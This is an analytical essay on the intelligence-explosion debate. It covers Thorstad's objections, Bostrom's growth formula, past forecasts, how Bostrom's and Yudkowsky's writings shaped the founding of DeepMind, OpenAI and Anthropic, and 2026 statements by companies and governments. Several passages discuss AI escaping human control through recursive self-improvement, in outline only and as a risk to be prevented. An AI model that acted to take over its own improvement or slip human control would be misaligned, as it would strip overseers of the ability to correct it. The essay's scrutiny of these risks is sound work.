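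Physical limits could also slow an intelligence explosion. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they need more energy than engineers can easily supply without overheating them. Companies can still add computing power by buying more chips, but this requires more factories and power stations, which nobody can build within days. Physical limits are therefore a strong argument against an explosion within days, which would need most of its gains to come from better software, but a much weaker argument against one that takes years.

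Thorstad's last reason is that extra computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has led only to linear gains in performance. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially.

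METR published one the following year. The time horizon isn't a measure of general intelligence, and its early growth was easier than it looks, as Fithian showed. But whether growth looks linear also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad is right that nobody should read a thousandfold rise in computing power as a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but he can't infer from a chess rating that the practical effects will be modest.

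### What a doubling can't reveal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the dispute as a formula. The rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Effort rises as the machine starts to contribute to its own improvement, so the result depends mostly on how the difficulty changes.

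Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, scaled so that *I* = 1 when the machine contributes as much as all the people working on it. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + *I*. In Bostrom's illustrative model, difficulty is inversely proportional to intelligence, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The table compares this assumption about difficulty with two others, all starting from the same speed.

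| Difficulty of further improvement | Time for intelligence to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises (Bostrom's model) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in all three cases, although one leads to an explosion and another to two thousand years of slow improvement. Someone who measured only that doubling, with the uncertainty in METR's figures, could hardly tell the cases apart. Thorstad similarly criticized Chalmers for defending the proportionality thesis with a single example from the early days of computing.

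*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Evidence as of late 2026 establishes that AI is improving fast, at least at work a computer can check. It also shows that AI is doing a growing share of AI research and probably speeding it up. It doesn't show that this loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself, because people still choose the research directions and supply the chips, and nobody outside the AI companies has seen good data on whether each gain makes the next one easier.

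Therefore, even if Thorstad's case against an explosion is right, it only slightly weakens the priority claim. Even without one, models that keep improving and learn better judgement could surpass people within a period that today's decisions will influence. An explosion matters more to Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no second try, because slower progress would give developers more chances to prove him wrong.

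### How the two men's forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky's early dates were wrong. He predicted the Singularity for 2021 and wanted a self-improving AI by 2010. He later became much more reluctant to give dates, and some of his newer forecasts have done well. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This one result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by only about two to one, and both men had thought it unlikely.

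Bostrom was more careful from the start. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), he set out a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of this century, though he later clarified that he thought the chance of it arriving by 2033 was less than even. He estimated that matching the brain would take at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, and expected computers to reach that speed between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputer passed it in 2018.

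Since then, Bostrom has sometimes expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In 2014 he wrote that programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade if they kept improving at the recent rate. Two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players. Thorstad cites a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in which the median leading AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these answers left too little room for a late arrival. He now seems to have adjusted their forecasts in the wrong direction, though he could still turn out to be right.

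Neither Bostrom's nor Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden leap has been clearly tested. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and in 2014 he still thought it would probably take no more than a few years. In both forecasts, "human level" is a line that a machine crosses once. Actual systems have for years been better than most people at programming but weaker at work that needs judgement. This makes a leap in days look less likely, but Yudkowsky always expected the sudden leap to come after AI could do all AI research by itself.

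In 2017 Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan that unaligned AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Yudkowsky said he hoped to make good use of Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

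## Did these ideas speed the race to superintelligence?

Several founders of the leading AI companies took an early interest in superintelligence through transhumanist writers, some of whom were warning about it. Critics such as Torres think the writers helped start the race that now alarms them. Even some people who share Yudkowsky's fears agree. If they are right, Bostrom's premise that people can tell when they are reducing existential risk looks much weaker. There is good evidence that the writers influenced the founders, but much less about what would have happened without them.

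### How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis hoped to meet there with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the institute's main donors. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Metz and his colleagues later reported that Yudkowsky had made the introduction.

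Hassabis has told the chess story himself, so this link is well supported. He found a backer at the conference, but he already wanted to build intelligent machines and had taken a doctorate in neuroscience for that reason. Legg is a better example for the critics. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that any group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race, and two years later he helped found a company that didn't wait to solve it.

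The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the same book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

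The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is the best evidence for the charge, because Altman wrote it privately, before there was a company to defend. It doesn't show that Bostrom's book was decisive, because Musk had already invested in DeepMind, and he said in June 2014, before the book came out, that he put money into AI to keep an eye on it. The email does show that Altman feared Google, which had bought DeepMind in January 2014. The success of one company founded by people who took superintelligence seriously thus became a reason to found another.

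The pattern recurred in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they thought would be more careful. According to Anthropic's announcements, Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led its second, of $580 million. Tallinn had become concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and Bankman-Fried was then effective altruism's most prominent donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the movement's grant-making, also joined the first round.

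Open Philanthropy, the foundation Moskovitz funds, also had personal ties to OpenAI. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

This money mattered most at the start. The two rounds raised $704 million, not all of it from effective altruists, whereas Amazon and Google together promised Anthropic up to $6 billion in the autumn of 2023. Without its early backers, Anthropic might not have existed, or might have started later and smaller, but their money does not explain how large it became.

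The evidence about Amodei's own reading is second-hand. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, quotes a New York Times profile in which a friend remembers him enthusing in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Torres, the reporters also found that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had shaped Amodei's worldview. Amodei (2026) gives a different but compatible account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for serious diseases, including some that had affected his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that it would be the fastest way to find them.

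### The argument that spread

Altman and Amodei both relied on an argument that combines the warning with the promise of a technological paradise. They argued that somebody will build the machine anyway, so careful people should build it first. Altman makes this argument about Google in his email. Amodei (2026) makes it about governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to "authoritarian powers".

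Yudkowsky had relied on much the same argument until 2002, and Bostrom used a version of it in 2003. Anyone who accepts it and considers himself careful has a reason to start a company, which then gives other careful people another competitor to worry about.

Torres once found this reasoning persuasive. Reading Kurzweil in about 2006, Torres was mortified by the estimate that humanity had a "better than even chance" of surviving its own technology, which meant the chance of *not* surviving might be nearly half. The obvious response was not to build the technology, but Kurzweil's book persuaded Torres over time that nothing could stop it. Torres came to embrace the Singularity and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant, but now rejects the idea that it is inevitable.

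Torres and Amodei read the same book within about a year of each other. Torres now campaigns against the AI companies, while Amodei runs one. So the book can't have determined what its readers would do, though it evidently led both of them to spend years thinking about its subject.

### Altman's credit and Yudkowsky's blame

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for this.

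News reports have muddled Altman's remark about Yudkowsky. An AFP article in the Taipei Times says Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting OpenAI funded, but Altman was referring to DeepMind's funding. The article also names the wrong institute as the one Bostrom led. The remark is better evidence about the decision to start OpenAI, which Altman witnessed, than about DeepMind, where he was repeating what others had told him. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, and Altman was needling a man who wanted to outlaw OpenAI's main product.

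Yudkowsky has blamed Musk, writing on Twitter in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage that launching OpenAI did to humanity's chances of survival. He thought Musk had destroyed a fragile spirit of cooperation among AI developers by making everything depend on who built superintelligence. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, but in 2000 Yudkowsky's own plan was for his allies to build it before anybody else. In his defence, he had publicly repudiated that plan seven years before OpenAI existed, and he couldn't make his readers repudiate it too.

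### Would the race have happened anyway?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) explains the race more simply, arguing that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction attracts money. He describes a handful of companies with few restraints, racing to win customers and investment. He observes that Anthropic was by then leading that race and preparing to sell its shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. People could want a share of that market without having read Bostrom.

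Large companies were also buying AI talent before they had any reason to fear a rival inspired by the Singularity. In December 2012 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their small company. According to Metz, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese firm Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind dropped out first and Google won with $44 million, so the result would probably have been similar if DeepMind had never existed. In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation published the network design behind today's chatbots.

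Military competition explains less about how the companies began. The US defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, fifteen years after the founding of DeepMind. But rivalry between states helps explain why the race is so hard to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

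However, the commercial explanation overlaps with the charge against the writers. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of superintelligence, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed the largest firms how much money there was in chatbots. Google had comparable technology that it had been reluctant to release, and it then hurried to catch up.

The ideas probably brought the race forward by some years and influenced who took part, in a field that was going to attract enormous sums anyway. "Some years" is a guess, because nobody can know how the last two decades would have gone without the Singularity Summit.

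The case that worried founders are speeding the race *now* doesn't depend on that guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is grave, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) to Amodei's strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example of safety that competitors feel pressure to follow. He argues that to carry out this strategy, a company has to race towards superintelligence, and that its racing induces others to race too. Amodei admits the tension, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also concedes in a footnote that a company could do some of this good without leading. Mowshowitz seizes on this concession, which makes safety a weaker reason to be first.

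### How far the priority had spread by November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies and a prime minister warned about losing control of AI.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its security once finished. He calls the delay very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-level access, along with a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement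 entirely. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and loosen them only as safeguards improve. They would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

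In London, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle that the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) asks other nations to adopt. Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, said that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The institute thought it highly uncertain whether AI could do this with no human involvement, which is the loop I. J. Good described in 1965. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more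 powerful systems. Burnham hopes for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

The concern has also appeared in China, where *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay in November warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Although the journal is official, a single essay does not establish policy.

In Washington, the term "superintelligence" has spread further than the worry about it. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

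So Bostrom and Yudkowsky have won a good deal of attention for their subject, but others have taken it up for different reasons from Bostrom's and without adopting Yudkowsky's remedy. The November appeals are mostly about helping living people by curing diseases, reducing poverty, defending computer systems and keeping humans in charge. None of them depends on the prospect of 10⁵² future lives. If OpenAI's leaders kept their word and nobody ever built superintelligence, the result might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

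Yudkowsky has sometimes spoken very differently. In March 2023 a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity. According to the AFP article, he replied that enough had to survive "to form a viable reproductive population", because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the reply. Prime ministers are unlikely to use that argument, and its absence in November suggests that politicians can take the danger seriously without it.

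### Two critics and a reply

Torres saw that autumn's events as a victory for the transhumanists. In the 9 November post, Torres argued that the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public treats as respectable, was moving towards the whole TESCREAL bundle. Torres's evidence included the profile of Amodei and an article in *The Economist* calling effective altruism the century's biggest idea. Torres was also founding an institute to oppose the bundle, and hoped that Democrats newly elected to Congress would listen.

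Torres is right that these ideas have spread beyond a mailing list. But press coverage doesn't show that the public accepts them, and the critics have gained an audience too. Torres reports, for example, that home-made magazines about TESCREAL have appeared in Seattle. Torres also told AFP in 2023 that profit motivated much of the talk about extinction, though not Yudkowsky's.

Anthropic's record-breaking sale of shares prompted an interview with William MacAskill, who expected the sale to release a great deal of money for charity. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who posts as nescio13 (2026), complained that the interviewer never asked whether effective altruism was also responsible for "hurtling us toward a mass extinction". He compared the windfall to winning a hand of whist on the *Titanic*. Schliesser objects to longtermism but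 not to effective altruism, and was glad that his friends in the movement could hold their heads up again after the Bankman-Fried affair.

Schliesser thinks "accelerationists" run the leading companies and won't give the rest of society time to adapt. He draws on the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had just taken his well-known neural networks textbook offline to avoid helping train people for such work. Nielsen asks what would have happened if all the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the ozone hole, had arrived in 1901, with an equally hard set in 1902 and another in 1903. He doubts that aligned AI would solve this, because the danger comes from the speed of change, whoever controls the machines. He also suspects that training more alignment researchers makes things worse, since their work speeds up the adoption of AI. Schliesser is a little more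 hopeful, because countries did cope with several of these problems at once, but they had decades to do it, so a six-week delay would help little.

A defender of the worried founders would argue that if Google, Microsoft and Baidu were going to build powerful AI anyway, then without these writers the world might have had the same machines somewhat later, built by people who had never heard of alignment. Amodei makes this case for Anthropic, claiming that a careful company could reduce the total risk. As evidence, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become interested in the same practice. That is plausible, but it comes from a chief executive describing his own strategy, and it doesn't measure the harm from the extra competition.

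Bostrom's defenders could add that a warning can be true even if some people react to it badly. That is correct, and nothing in OpenAI's history shows that extinction would matter less than he thought. But his case for priority was also advice about what to do. He argued in 2003 that safety matters far more than timing, so the founders' care would justify the extra haste if it lowered the risk by more than their rivalry raised it. Some people founded companies on the assumption that they knew which effect was larger, but nobody has measured either.
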